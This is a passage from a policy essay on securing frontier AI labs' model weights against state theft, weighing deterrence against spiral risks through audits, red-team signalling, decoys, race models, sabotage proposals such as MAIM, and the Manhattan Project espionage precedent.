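A lab that follows Kerckhoffs's principle when designing a defence may still have good reasons not to publish the design. Outside experts can find flaws in a published design and report them, but spies can find the same flaws and keep quiet. A lab that names its suppliers gives spies more companies to break into. Some defences will also depend on government secrets. According to Gupta, the former White House security official Brianna Rosen argued that labs need access to classified threat assessments. A lab that showed how it used those assessments would reveal what American intelligence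 knows about foreign hackers.

Much of what a lab wants to hide may leak anyway. Employees work with the security rules every day, and many of them later join competitors. A rival state with one good informant could learn that a lab is well defended, along with some of the details. The lab's security would then deter that state somewhat without any announcement, provided the defences still work when those details are known.

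### Showing that a defence works

The United States got around this problem with stealth aircraft, which are hard to see on radar. In the 1980s it let the Soviet Union learn that the aircraft worked while misleading it about how. One of the deception's chief architects has claimed that the Pentagon planted false technical information. In 1988 the CIA had no evidence that the Soviets had built a system to counter stealth. Green and Long think this partial disclosure may have strengthened deterrence.

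Holmes (2020), in *Article Review 145*, recommends the same approach for weapons in general, with a government revealing what a weapon can do and hiding the technical data. For an AI lab, that would mean convincing rivals that an operation against it would probably fail, without telling them why. An independent rating, an attack by hired testers, a published standard or a caught intruder might each do this.

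#### Audits and ratings

A rival could learn from a lab's rating on RAND's scale roughly which attackers the lab can stop, without learning what its defences are. But an honest rating would also reveal weakness. If the December 2026 reports about OpenAI and Anthropic were accurate, every spy service could learn from them that two of the most valuable targets were not ready for a state attack. In the invented example, a rival's expected gain rises from $95 million to $200 million when it learns that a lab is weak. A lab therefore does better to have its weaknesses assessed privately and fix them before publishing the rating, even though rivals may draw their own conclusions in the meantime.

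The rival also has to trust the auditor, whom the lab would probably be paying. Auditors normally worry that their mistakes will be exposed, but if a state steals from a certified lab, the thief may be the only one who knows the certificate was wrong. Auditors also learn a lot about the defences they inspect, so a spy service could try to steal from the auditor instead.

The White House accord of September 2026 provides for outside auditors, but apparently not for audits of defences against the theft of model weights. Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the one-page document voluntarily, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). Each company promised to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" who would check its controls. Those controls concern what the models do, such as whether they break into other systems,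 according to The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). None of the accord's four layers of oversight mentions the theft of weights.

Even if the audits covered theft, rivals might learn nothing from them. The auditors report to a committee of the company's board, and the accord doesn't establish a common auditor or testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. One company could therefore pass a much easier audit than another. On 3 December the companies agreed to hire their auditors by the end of the year and to have minimum standards for internal controls in place by 31 January 2027 (CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026)). They have also promised to meet to develop common standards, which could include protecting model weights.

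Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, has called for independent evaluators to get access to developers' internal systems so they can assess the models' capabilities and safety measures, according to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers*. Evaluators with that access would also be well placed to judge security.

#### Published standards

California's SB 53, passed in 2025, requires the largest AI developers to publish a framework that covers how they protect unreleased model weights, though they may redact details that would compromise security. A developer that makes a false statement about following its framework risks a fine of up to $1 million per violation. This makes its statements slightly more credible than a claim with no penalty behind it, but a fine of that size would hardly discourage a company with billions of dollars in revenue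 from bluffing. The law also does not require outsiders to check the defences.

#### Hired attackers

A lab can hire a "red team", specialists who try to break in as a real attacker would, and publish the result but not the methods. In the invented example, a strong lab would survive five independent attacks 77 per cent of the time, and a weak lab only 8 per cent. The result would persuade a rival if the testers were about as good as the rival's own hackers. Few hired teams are likely to match a leading state's hackers, and a weak lab could choose mediocre testers and announce that they failed to break in. A lab that wants rivals to take the test seriously should name the team and say how long it had and what it was allowed to try.

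The tests also improve the defences. Holmes points out that people who never practise with a secret weapon under realistic conditions are likely to use it badly. The same is true of a lab's defence if it is so secret that nobody has tried to get past it.

#### Caught intruders

A lab that announces it has caught a spy gives good evidence that it can catch spies, especially if prosecutors confirm the story. The announcement mostly informs other rivals, since the spy's own government may already know. But it also reveals that a spy got in. OpenAI found the recorder in its meeting room quickly, which suggests good security, but prosecutors allege that an employee had already been recording meetings for weeks, so a rival could find the case either discouraging or encouraging.

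Announcing that it caught an intruder can also help a lab's next intruder, just as exposure prompted one of the Chinese groups FireEye tracked to replace its tools. The lab can reduce this risk by not saying how it caught the intruder, but the less detail it gives, the less evidence it offers for its claim.

#### Appearances

Observers may judge security by the most visible measures. Holmes recalls the strategist Edward Luttwak's observation that Soviet warships in the Cold War looked formidable because they carried missiles, guns and antennae on their upper decks. American warships had far better technology but looked less impressive because they stored their missiles inside the hull. At an AI lab, guards and fingerprint scanners are easy to notice, while a limit on outgoing data is a setting on a machine in a locked room. A weak lab can buy scanners, so a careful rival would not take them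 as proof of strength.

A rival might even see a display of defences as a sign of trouble. According to CSIS's *Competition in the Shadow of Technology*, states sometimes reveal secret capabilities to make up for weakness on the battlefield. A lab that suddenly started advertising its security after a break-in would likewise look as if it were making up for a weakness.

### Can it pay to look weak?

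A strong state sometimes has a reason to hide its strength. Slantchev's example is China's entry into the Korean War. In the autumn of 1950, as American leaders were deciding whether to conquer North Korea, China threatened to intervene if they did. The Americans saw no large movement of troops across the border and concluded that China was bluffing. In late November their commanders still estimated that at most about 70,000 Chinese soldiers were in the country. In fact more than 300,000 were there, having marched at night over mountain roads. They shattered the offensive that General Douglas MacArthur had expected to end the war by Christmas.

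Slantchev doubts that the Chinese wanted this war. A visible army might have deterred the Americans, but if deterrence had failed, American aircraft could have bombed that army before it reached the front. China's leaders gave up some chance of preventing a war in order to do better if one came.

In Slantchev's model, one side makes a demand and the other accepts it or fights. A large demand suggests strength, so an opponent that refuses it makes expensive preparations for the fight. A strong side therefore sometimes makes the small demand that a weak side would make. The strong side then gets a worse bargain if the opponent accepts, but an easier fight if the opponent refuses.

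A lab that proves its strength can face the same difficulty. Suppose the rival now values the model at $4,000 million. It can send an ordinary team for $200 million or its best team, with rarer tools, for $500 million. Against a weak lab, the best team raises the chance of success from 40 to 45 per cent, a gain worth $200 million, which doesn't justify the extra $300 million. Against a strong lab, it raises the chance from 5 to 15 per cent, a gain worth $400 million, so the rival does better to send its best team.

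A rival that thinks the lab is probably weak sends its ordinary team, which succeeds 5 per cent of the time if the lab is secretly strong. If the lab proves its strength, the rival sends its best team instead, which succeeds 15 per cent of the time, so the proof triples the lab's risk of losing the model. If the rival valued the model at $1 billion, the same proof would deter it from sending either team.

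Looking weak does not help against a rival that wants the AI model badly enough. A rival that values it at $100 billion sends its best team whatever it believes about the lab, because even a small improvement in its chance of success is worth more than $300 million. Similarly, in Slantchev's model, a strong side pretends to be weak less often when it would gain more from catching its opponent unprepared, because an opponent with that much to lose prepares anyway.

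Spies therefore cannot safely assume that a lab with no visible security is weak, which gives a strong lab that hides its defences a little more protection than the earlier example suggested. The comparison with China is imperfect, because surprise may win an army a battle but mostly just lets a lab keep what it had. A counterintelligence service has more to gain, since it can study the tools and methods of the spies it traps.

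Erik Gartzke and Jon Lindsay made a broader case for deception in *Weaving Tangled Webs* (2015). They thought people exaggerate the attacker's advantage in cyberspace because they confuse how easy it is to deceive somebody online with how easy it is to attack. Hackers depend on passing for legitimate users, and defenders can deceive them in turn by disguising valuable files and laying traps. A hacker who suspects traps has to move cautiously through a complicated network or risk ruining the operation.

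Decoys can deter because a lab can announce that it uses them and keep only their locations secret, like the key in Kerckhoffs's principle. But a convincing decoy of a model is hard to make. A thief can run the stolen file and see how well it works, so the decoy would have to be a good model itself. False research notes are harder to check, and a rival might spend months of computing time on a training method that doesn't work. The lab's own researchers might do the same unless the lab told them which notes were false, and then any of them could tell a spy.

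### What hidden defences still do

A hidden defence deters nobody at first, but it still stops thieves, and it can deter them later because a rival learns from failed attempts. In the original example, with the $1,000 million model, the rival starts out 70 per cent sure that the lab is weak. Weak labs stop 60 per cent of attempts and strong ones 95 per cent, so each failure makes the rival think the lab is more likely to be strong.

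| Failed attempts so far | Chance that the lab is weak | Rival's estimate of its chance next time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70% | 29.5% |
| 1 | 60% | 26% |
| 2 | 48% | 22% |
| 3 | 37% | 18% |

After three failures the estimate falls below 20 per cent, the rival's break-even point, and the rival gives up. Even if the lab is strong, there is about a 14 per cent chance that one of the three attempts succeeds. The lab would have avoided that risk if the rival had perfect evidence of its strength. The calculation also assumes that the rival knows when it has failed, but a thief who has taken a convincing decoy may not.

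Showing a defence therefore helps less than having one. A weak lab in this example would have a 78 per cent chance of losing its model within three attempts. Becoming strong in secret cuts that to 14 per cent, and proving its strength cuts it to zero if proof can deter the rival. A lab with limited money should usually spend it on defences before publicity.

Secrecy also limits how far hardening can provoke rival states, because Beijing cannot feel threatened by an alarm setting or an encrypted file that it knows nothing about. People who expect hardening to feed a spiral therefore need to say which measures a rival would notice. It would probably notice if a lab moved to a guarded government site or dismissed its foreign staff. These measures are also the most likely to deter a thief, so a lab that relies on them risks alarming rival states.

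Some hidden defences can provoke a rival that discovers them. Ben Buchanan, the former White House adviser who testified in July 2026, argued in his book *The Cybersecurity Dilemma* that states sometimes break into each other's important networks to protect their own, according to Defense One (2017). For example, an American agency might enter the computers of a Chinese hacking unit to find out which labs it planned to steal from. The agency would consider this defensive, but Chinese officials who found the intruder could not easily tell whether it had come to watch or to prepare an attack, and might respond with intrusions of their own.

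## Would secure labs calm or inflame the competition between states?

If labs became hard to steal from, rival states would have to rely on their own research, agree to some limits, or find another way to stop the leader. Supporters of stronger security expect this to make the competition more stable. Critics expect a frightened rival to race harder or attack.

### What a protected lead could buy

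The argument that secure labs would calm the competition begins with Aschenbrenner's point that a long enough lead leaves time to make AI safe. Fear of being overtaken can also lead a government to build an AI it considers dangerous. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) describe a hypothetical case in which the United States is about to build artificial superintelligence (ASI), AI that vastly exceeds people at nearly all intellectual tasks. Washington sees a 10 per cent chance of losing control of the system if it goes ahead, and a 20 per cent chance that China will build one if it holds back. It goes ahead because it considers the two outcomes equally bad.

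If China's chances depended mostly on stolen American work, better security might cut them from 20 per cent to 5, and the same government would then do better to wait. If China could succeed through its own research, better security would make little difference to the decision.

Theft also lets a rival free-ride on the leader's spending. Suppose the leader's research moves twice as fast as the rival's. After two years without theft, the rival is a year behind. If it steals the leader's best model at the end of each year, it is never more than six months behind, and the leader's spending on faster research speeds up the rival too. Securing the weights would not end this entirely, because distillation requires only the model's answers, as CNAS pointed out.

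A treaty should also be easier to sign if neither side can exploit it by stealing. *The IAEA Solution* models a bargain in which the laggard gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. A laggard that can steal those discoveries has less reason to accept the deal.

Katzke and Futerman think states face a "trust dilemma", in which each prefers to hold back as long as the other does. In their illustrative payoffs, each side gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. Let t be the chance that the other side holds back. On average, holding back is then worth 10t and racing is worth 2t + (1 − t). Holding back is better when t is above one ninth, or about 11 per cent, so with these payoffs a state needs only a little trust in the other to hold back.

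Suppose that a state could sign the agreement, steal the other side's best model and build on it, and that this raises its payoff for cheating from 2 to 8. It would then hold back only if it put t above 33 per cent. If cheating paid more than 10, it would cheat however much it trusted the other side. The trust dilemma would then become a prisoner's dilemma, where each side does better by racing whatever the other does.

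But a treaty also needs verification. Katzke and Futerman cite research by Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare because inspections thorough enough to prove compliance often expose military secrets. A lab that can protect its weights from theft risks less by admitting inspectors, but a government that has secured its labs against spies may still be reluctant to let in a rival's officials. The September 2026 White House accord does not resolve this problem because it does not mention protecting weights.

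### How a sealed lab could frighten a rival

Katzke and Futerman accept, for the sake of argument, three beliefs held by people who want America to race for ASI: ASI would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, states understand this, and states care above all about survival. They argue that, on these assumptions, an American project leads to trouble whether or not its security works. America's rivals keep pace if their spies can get in, but if security keeps the spies out, those rivals may conclude that only force will prevent their defeat.

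The danger is greatest for a country that relies on nuclear weapons to deter attack. If ASI could find and disable those weapons, the country would be at the mercy of whoever owned the ASI. Advocates of racing have given such countries reason to worry. Katzke and Futerman quote Aschenbrenner's prediction that those who have superintelligence "will wield complete dominance over those who don't". They also quote Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who wanted democracies to use AI for "robust military superiority". When an AI company tightens security after making such statements, it can look to rival states like a weapons programme.

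On this view, a rival that expects to copy the winning model has less to fear from losing. Stronger security removes that reassurance, so the rival may respond by putting more money into its own project, cutting back on safety, or hiding its labs in turn. The United States would then lose sight of Chinese work that it can follow fairly easily today, while Chinese companies still publish many of their models.

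A rival that can't see into the labs also has to guess how far ahead they are. This uncertainty can be dangerous, as American fears of a German bomb suggest. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) attribute part of the Manhattan Project's willingness to put speed before safety to uncertainty about German progress. The physicist Edward Teller had worried that a nuclear explosion might set the atmosphere alight, and remained uneasy until the first test even after calculations showed this to be very unlikely. In 1947 Albert Einstein said he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known the Germans would fail.

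Better information might not have stopped the Manhattan Project, though. In late 1944 American investigators in Strasbourg found papers showing that Germany was nowhere near a bomb. Work at Los Alamos continued, and Joseph Rotblat was the only scientist known to have left for reasons of conscience.

The case against hardening labs is also weaker for an ordinary commercial model. A government would hardly risk war with a nuclear power over a product that will be out of date in six months. Katzke and Futerman are writing about a state project to build a decisive weapon, and their argument applies to today's labs only to the extent that rivals already see them as such a project.

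They also doubt that anyone could hide such a project, because electricity use, supply chains and the movements of researchers would give it away. This weakens the claim that security would keep the rival from seeing the project, but the rival might still be unable to tell how close it is to finishing. Securing the weights need not cause this uncertainty if the lab or its government is willing to tell outsiders what it is building.

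### What two models of a race find

Two mathematical models help separate the effect of a lead from the effect of information. Neither includes espionage, so applying them to theft takes some interpretation.

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, model several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the chance that its AI works properly. If the AI doesn't work properly, there is a disaster. A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team wins safely, where e measures enmity. When e is 1, a rival's safe win is as bad for a team as a disaster.

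When all teams know each other's capabilities, the leader can keep a safety level equal to its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1. With a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader chooses 0.6. To overtake it, the second team would have to cut its own safety to just below 0.3, which would make winning worth just under 0.3. Losing is worth 0.3, because the leader succeeds 60 per cent of the time and its success is worth half a victory to the second team. The second team therefore has no reason to lower its safety that far.

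This model is the best formal support for the idea that a protected lead lets the leader be more cautious. With an enmity of 1, a lead of 0.5 allows a safety level of 0.5. If theft shrank the lead to 0.1, the leader's safety level would fall to 0.1, and the chance of disaster would rise from 50 to 90 per cent. Theft could also bring in competitors that would otherwise have no chance, and when capabilities are public, each extra team increases the danger.

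The spiral objection fits the same formula, in which the safety level is the lead divided by enmity. Suppose hardening protects a lead of 0.5 but doubles enmity from 0.5 to 1. The safety level then falls from 1 to 0.5. Hardening is still worth it if theft would otherwise have cut the lead to 0.1, because the safety level would then have been 0.2 even at the lower enmity. Armstrong and colleagues treat enmity as fixed, so we can't use their model to estimate how much hardening would increase it.

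They were surprised to find that information tends to make races more dangerous. Their formulas give these chances of disaster for two teams:

| Enmity (e) | Importance of capability (μ) | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 4 | 0% | 5% | 12% |

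When skill matters much more than corner-cutting (high μ), a team that knows only its own capability takes risks only if it is weak, and two weak teams seldom meet. When capabilities are public, strong teams also take risks if they find that their capabilities are close. When μ and enmity are both low, however, public knowledge of capabilities is safer than private knowledge. Armstrong and colleagues also mention that secrecy can make it harder to build the trust an agreement needs.

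Emery-Xu and colleagues dropped Armstrong and colleagues' assumption that the highest score always wins. In their model two states compete, and luck also plays a part. A parameter m, which they call decisiveness, sets how much a small lead in performance matters. A state that leads by 0.2 has a 55 per cent chance of winning when m is 1, 73 per cent when m is 5, and 98 per cent when m is 20. The model by Armstrong and colleagues is the extreme case, in which m is infinite.

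More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because cutting corners on safety does more to help a state win. When states learn how far apart they are, they compete less if the gap is large but cut safety sharply to win if it is small. Emery-Xu and colleagues found that public knowledge is more dangerous than private knowledge only when decisiveness is high, and that it makes everyone safer in less decisive races.

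How much secrecy is desirable should depend on how AI progress works. If a small lead would keep growing because AI systems design better AI systems, hiding capabilities may be safer. If progress depends on luck and scattered discoveries, openness is better, and a lab should guard its weights while letting others know roughly what its models can do. But both models assume that information is either shared or private for both sides, whereas hardening mostly limits what the rival knows about the leader. The rival can also still buy access to the leader's public models and test them.

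Emery-Xu and colleagues also found that a race is more dangerous when the eventual loser has more influence on safety, because each side relies partly on the other to be careful. Theft might have a related effect, since it leaves the loser with a powerful model that it did not build and may not know how to control.

A lead does not always calm the competition, however. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, another model of risky technology races, finds that a moderately hostile laggard won't use a dangerous technology unless it catches up, which favours keeping it behind. But according to Emery-Xu and colleagues' summary of the model, a larger gap increases the risk when enmity is high. A bitter rival that is far behind has little to lose from taking chances, and securing the leader's labs would keep it far behind.

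### Would hardening invite sabotage?

In both race models, a state can beat a rival only by getting there first, but real states can also sabotage a rival's project. In 2025, Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google head Eric Schmidt and technology executive Alexandr Wang proposed mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM. They expected rivals to sabotage any great power that came close to superintelligence, starting with cyberattacks and possibly ending with missiles. They hoped that if everyone knew this, nobody would try to pull decisively ahead.

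Under MAIM, peace depends on AI projects staying vulnerable to sabotage. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, recommend that states avoid hardening their projects against sabotage in ways that others could see as a drastic escalation. They think a state that does so anyway, while refusing demands for transparency, will give its rivals "ample confirmation" of its belligerent intentions. They also warn that countries with weak AI programmes, such as Russia, might prefer outright war if they lost hope of disrupting the leader or stealing its best models.

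In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney argues that people who want MAIM to work should not pursue the top level of lab security. With weaker security, rivals could watch AI projects and disrupt them by hacking, so they would have less need for missiles. He writes that people who would rather see America race should harden data centres in advance.

Delaney thinks MAIM will probably not happen. He puts its chance at about 25 per cent by multiplying the probabilities of three claims. The first, at 70 per cent, is that China expects to lose nearly all its power if America alone gets superintelligence. The second, at 60 per cent if the first holds, is that China then delays American AI by at least six months through sabotage. The third, also at 60 per cent, is that America backs down instead of risking a world war.

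Theft is one of his reasons for doubting the second claim. If China can still steal unsecured weights late in the race, it may never fall far enough behind to need sabotage. He adds that a shortage of chips might keep China behind even with the same models. A commenter on an earlier essay by Delaney and Peter Wildeford called weight theft arguably a form of sabotage, since it also narrows the gap.

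An invented example shows how closing off theft could lead to sabotage. A rival expects to lose 1,000 if the leader pulls far ahead. Stealing the leader's model costs 50 and prevents the loss if it works. Sabotage can also prevent the loss, but it brings retaliation that costs the rival 400 whether or not it works. Theft succeeds 60 per cent of the time against a weak lab and 2 per cent against a strong one. Sabotage succeeds 70 per cent of the time against an exposed data centre and 20 per cent against a protected one.

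| The rival's choice | Expected loss if the stakes are 1,000 | Expected loss if the stakes are 300 |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 1,000 | 300 |
| Steal from a weak lab | 450 | 170 |
| Steal from a strong lab | 1,030 | 344 |
| Sabotage an exposed data centre | 700 | 490 |
| Sabotage a protected data centre | 1,200 | 640 |

In the deterrence model, the rival steals from a weakly secured lab whatever the stakes. Once the lab secures its weights, a rival with modest stakes gives up, but one that fears ruin turns to sabotage if the data centre is still exposed. Protecting the data centre removes that option too. A rival that fears ruin then has no easy way to relieve that fear, so it may negotiate or consider something worse.

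Theft and sabotage call for partly different defences, since limiting outgoing data does not stop a destructive program or a missile. Katzke and Futerman add that extreme security would probably concentrate the work in fewer places, giving an attacker a better target.

Iran's nuclear programme, which Hendrycks and Khoja use as a comparison, suggests that hardening a site can also lead an attacker to use more force. After building an enrichment plant at Natanz, Iran built another inside a mountain at Fordow. In June 2025 the United States dropped its heaviest bunker-busting bombs on the Fordow plant. Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with, but China would have to consider whether an attack on American data centres might lead to nuclear war.

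In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, Wildeford and Delaney argue that threats of sabotage may not be believable, because the American nuclear posture review of 2018 left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. They add that nuclear deterrence had a clear trigger, the visible launch of missiles, whereas AI improves in small steps, so a state might never find the moment to act. Destroyed data centres can be rebuilt, and developers may spread training across several sites or move it underground. They suggest that America could instead harden its projects and threaten massive retaliation, though they call this risky.

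Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM does not need a retaliatory strike, because it works by disabling the project itself, or a precise trigger, because some vagueness can also deter. They propose one warning sign, the point at which large numbers of AI systems run AI research without people. They expect superintelligence to take months or years from there, which would leave rivals time to act.

Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND raise another objection that is harder to answer. A state that stops its AI project for fear of sabotage loses the project, just as it would if the project were sabotaged, so it might as well carry on. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that threats could at least steer a determined state away from the most dangerous methods, but that would achieve less than preventing a race.

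*Refining MAIM*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, also concluded that the proposal fails to meet the conditions for stable deterrence. Formal models don't settle whether states would sabotage each other, because the results depend on the payoffs they assume. Katzke and Futerman's payoffs allow both sides to hold back, while RAND's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* starts from a prisoner's dilemma and finds that the United States and China would sabotage each other.

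Deliberately leaving the labs open would be a risky way to reassure Beijing, because criminals and other governments could exploit the same weaknesses. Protecting the labs without trying to dominate is more promising. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes making the American AI industry more resilient and preparing defences against hostile AI, whoever leads in AI. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* combines resilience with mutual restraint and assurances, as an alternative to threats of preventive war. Both approaches resemble the passive invulnerability that Jervis favoured, though a rival would still have to believe the assurances.

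### What Soviet spies did to the nuclear rivalry

The Manhattan Project is the closest precedent for a sealed laboratory building something that rivals feared. The army put the bomb designers on an isolated plateau at Los Alamos, New Mexico, fenced the site, read their mail, and told most workers across the project only what their jobs required.

The secrecy itself attracted notice. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov saw that American and British scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission. He guessed that they were working on a bomb and wrote to Stalin, urging him to start work on one too. Soviet spies had also reported on the British project by then, and Stalin approved a small programme.

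The most important spies at Los Alamos were authorized to be there. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist and committed communist, came with the British team after British officials cleared him. In June 1945 he gave the Soviets a detailed description of the plutonium bomb. Theodore Hall, an American physicist, had volunteered to spy for them in 1944, when he was 19. He and Fuchs did not know about each other, so Moscow could check one account against the other. Physical security could do little to stop either man. Hall later explained that he had feared an American monopoly on the bomb, so the prospect of a successful, exclusive project gave him a reason to leak. An AI lab that seemed to be seeking dominance might give its own staff the same reason.

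The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, using a design that closely followed the American one. Historians commonly estimate that espionage saved a year or two, which implies that without spies the Soviet Union would have had a bomb in about 1950 or 1951. Espionage didn't save more time partly because Soviet scientists checked the stolen material themselves, and partly because the country was short of uranium, which documents couldn't supply. A shortage of chips may similarly limit what a state gains by stealing AI model weights, although weights, unlike a blueprint, are ready to use.

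The four years in which only the United States had atomic bombs were not calm. Within two weeks of the bombing of Hiroshima, Stalin ordered an all-out effort to build a bomb, as the spiral model would predict. In 1946 the United States proposed international control of atomic energy, but it wanted to keep its bombs until the controls were in place, while the Soviet Union wanted them destroyed first, and the talks failed. In 1948 Stalin blockaded West Berlin even though the Soviet Union still had no atomic weapons.

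The end of the American nuclear monopoly made the rivalry worse at first. American intelligence had thought 1953 the most likely date for a Soviet bomb, so the 1949 test came as a shock. In January 1950 Truman ordered work on the hydrogen bomb to go ahead. The American stockpile grew from fewer than 200 warheads in 1949 to more than 1,000 in 1953. The Soviet Union was far from parity, with only a handful of bombs in 1950 and few ways of delivering them to American cities. Whatever stability came from each side's ability to destroy the other took many more years to develop, and the Berlin and Cuban crises happened in the meantime.

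Better security at Los Alamos would probably have postponed the shock of the first Soviet atomic test. It might also have affected the Korean War, which began in June 1950, ten months after the test. Having the bomb may have made Stalin more willing to approve the North Korean invasion. But he had other reasons for confidence, including the communist victory in China and the withdrawal of American combat troops from South Korea, so he might have approved it anyway.

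## When does the deterrence model fit better than the spiral model?

Stalin's record could support either model, because he wanted to expand Soviet power and also feared the American bomb. It is just as hard to tell which motive lies behind China's interest in American AI, but political scientists have proposed several tests that help distinguish the two.

According to MIT OpenCourseWare's notes on the two models, from Stephen Van Evera's course on American foreign policy, threats and concessions sometimes both work and sometimes both fail, so the choice between them matters most when one would work and the other would make things worse. Van Evera teaches students to ask four things about the other state: whether it is an aggressor and knows it, whether it believes its claims are legitimate, how strong it is, and whether the stakes are cumulative, meaning that each gain makes the next one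 easier.

### Is China an aggressor, and does it know it?

A state that knows it is an aggressor usually assumes that others know it too, so it sees any concession as a sign of weakness. But some aggressors don't see themselves that way. For example, Germany under Kaiser Wilhelm II forgot each aggressive act as soon as it was over. Conciliation may be safer with a state like that.

China has long acquired foreign technology. Lohn traced this from Titan Rain, a set of attacks on the US government and defence contractors more than twenty years ago, to Operation Aurora, which took intellectual property from American technology companies in 2009. According to Mint, Western countries have also accused China of taking designs for the F-35 fighter, a foam that makes submarines buoyant, and genetically modified corn seed from Iowa.

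This record shows a strong desire for technology, but a state that only wanted to be safe might want it just as much. In the sharper test Jervis described, governments pay special attention to actions that a state content with the status quo would have no reason to take, such as building a railway with no commercial value. By this test, taking corn seed and chatbot answers is weak evidence of aggression, because any company could profit from them.

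Break-ins at power and water systems are stronger evidence for the deterrence model. The United States has warned that China is placing malware in other countries' infrastructure, ready to trigger in a conflict, which has no commercial purpose. But a government that expected to fight over Taiwan might make the same preparations and consider them defensive.

Chinese officials describe their country as threatened. In September 2026 Chen Yixin, who heads the Ministry of State Security, wrote that advances in AI were "directly threatening our political security, system security and ideological security". The Communist Party uses these terms largely to mean its own hold on power. Xi Jinping has cited the sudden collapse of the Soviet Union as a warning against loosening the party's control. In 2016 he told officials that security is the prerequisite for development and development the guarantee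 of security. On that view, almost any useful technology makes the party safer, so Beijing can regard nearly any theft as defensive.

An aggressor is unlikely to publish its plans, so official statements are weak evidence of peaceful intentions. Chen's fear may be real, but the head of a security ministry also gains money and powers when the party feels threatened. The fear does not fit either model well, because much of it concerns China's own citizens. Better security at an American lab would not stop a chatbot from spreading forbidden ideas in China.

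### Legitimacy, strength and cumulative stakes

Van Evera argues in his course notes that giving in to a claim the other side knows is illegitimate suggests general weakness, because it sets a wider precedent. Beijing may not see distillation as illegitimate. China's commerce ministry calls it a neutral method, and some outsiders partly agree. Graylin wrote in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, an essay for the Asia Society, that most or all labs distil their own models and one another's, even within one country. He added that the American company Cursor had adapted the Chinese model Kimi K2.5 and presented the resulting coding model as its own. But Kimi K2.5 was free to download, whereas the Chinese companies allegedly used thousands of false accounts. An official who sincerely thinks distillation is fair would not see American inaction as surrender.

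The United States is more likely to look weak if it ignores a break-in to steal a lab's weights than if it ignores distillation. Beijing denies that it steals companies' secrets, and in 2015 Xi promised not to support such theft, so his government at least knows that others consider it illegitimate. If Washington discovered a break-in and did nothing, Beijing would know it had got away with the theft.

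The notes also warn that a strong state is more likely than a weak one to think its threats produced a concession. China is certainly strong. Graylin cites an Australian institute's finding that it leads in 66 of 74 critical technologies. But no lab left its servers poorly guarded because China had threatened it. The warning applies better to the administration's decision not to blacklist DeepSeek, which it made to avoid friction with Beijing.

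AI is a cumulative stake if a stolen model or method helps the thief build the next one. Graylin doubts that leads in AI last long enough for this to matter. He puts the gap between the best Chinese and American models at two or three months, while Lohn put it at about half a year. He also notes that the most popular model among Cursor's users changed nearly every month in 2025. But his figures cover only models already on sale, and an unreleased model that speeds up AI research could be worth much more. Successful copying would also produce a narrow gap.

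### Is China running the same race?

Both models look less relevant if China does not much want what the American labs are building. Lohn thought Chinese companies cared more about wide adoption, and warned Americans against assuming that Beijing shares their fixation on frontier AI.

Graylin makes the same argument with more figures. ByteDance's chatbot, Doubao, has more than 100 million daily users, and people have downloaded Alibaba's Qwen models more than 700 million times. He thinks Washington also mistakes many competing companies for a single state project. He says neither government knew much about DeepSeek's innovations before the company became famous in January 2025.

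By the spring of 2026, China had left advanced American chips unbought, which also supports this view. Beijing requires its companies to get approval before buying Nvidia's H200, and a government desperate to reach superintelligence first would probably have encouraged the purchases.

However, Lohn suggested that the chips may have gone unsold because the Communist Party fears relying on technology that the United States could cut off in a crisis. A government with that fear has a reason to steal a model rather than buy one, because Washington can't switch off a stolen copy, though the copy might still contain hidden sabotage.

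Graylin acknowledges that the Chinese state can direct its companies when it thinks critical interests are at stake, so their present strategy is only a rough guide to what Beijing would do later. He has spent 35 years helping American companies build technology businesses in China, which makes him well informed and may also make him sympathetic to trade. He raises a similar objection to the American labs, whose investors benefit if the government believes in a decisive race. To support his argument, he wrongly says neither country's 2025 AI action plan mentions the other. The American plan has a section on countering Chinese influence in international bodies.

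The evidence for a different race is good up to about 2025 but weaker since then, and Lohn himself saw China's motive to steal growing.

### Can a rival tell a lock from a weapon?

Jervis thought that states could largely escape the security dilemma if they could tell one another's defences from the means of attack. Peaceful states could then recognise each other, and aggressors would reveal themselves by buying offensive arms. Some diplomats at the disarmament talks between the world wars thought the distinction was impossible to make. The Spanish delegate Salvador de Madariaga said that whether a weapon was offensive depended on which end of it you were looking at. Jervis agreed that no simple definition works, but he thought some cases were clear. Forts cannot occupy a neighbour's land, and strengthening a missile silo does not make it easier to strike first.

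Protecting a lab's weights, like strengthening a missile silo, is a defensive measure. Nobody can use encryption or a limit on outgoing data to break into a rival's network, so a rival that learned of these measures would have little reason to mistake them for weapons.

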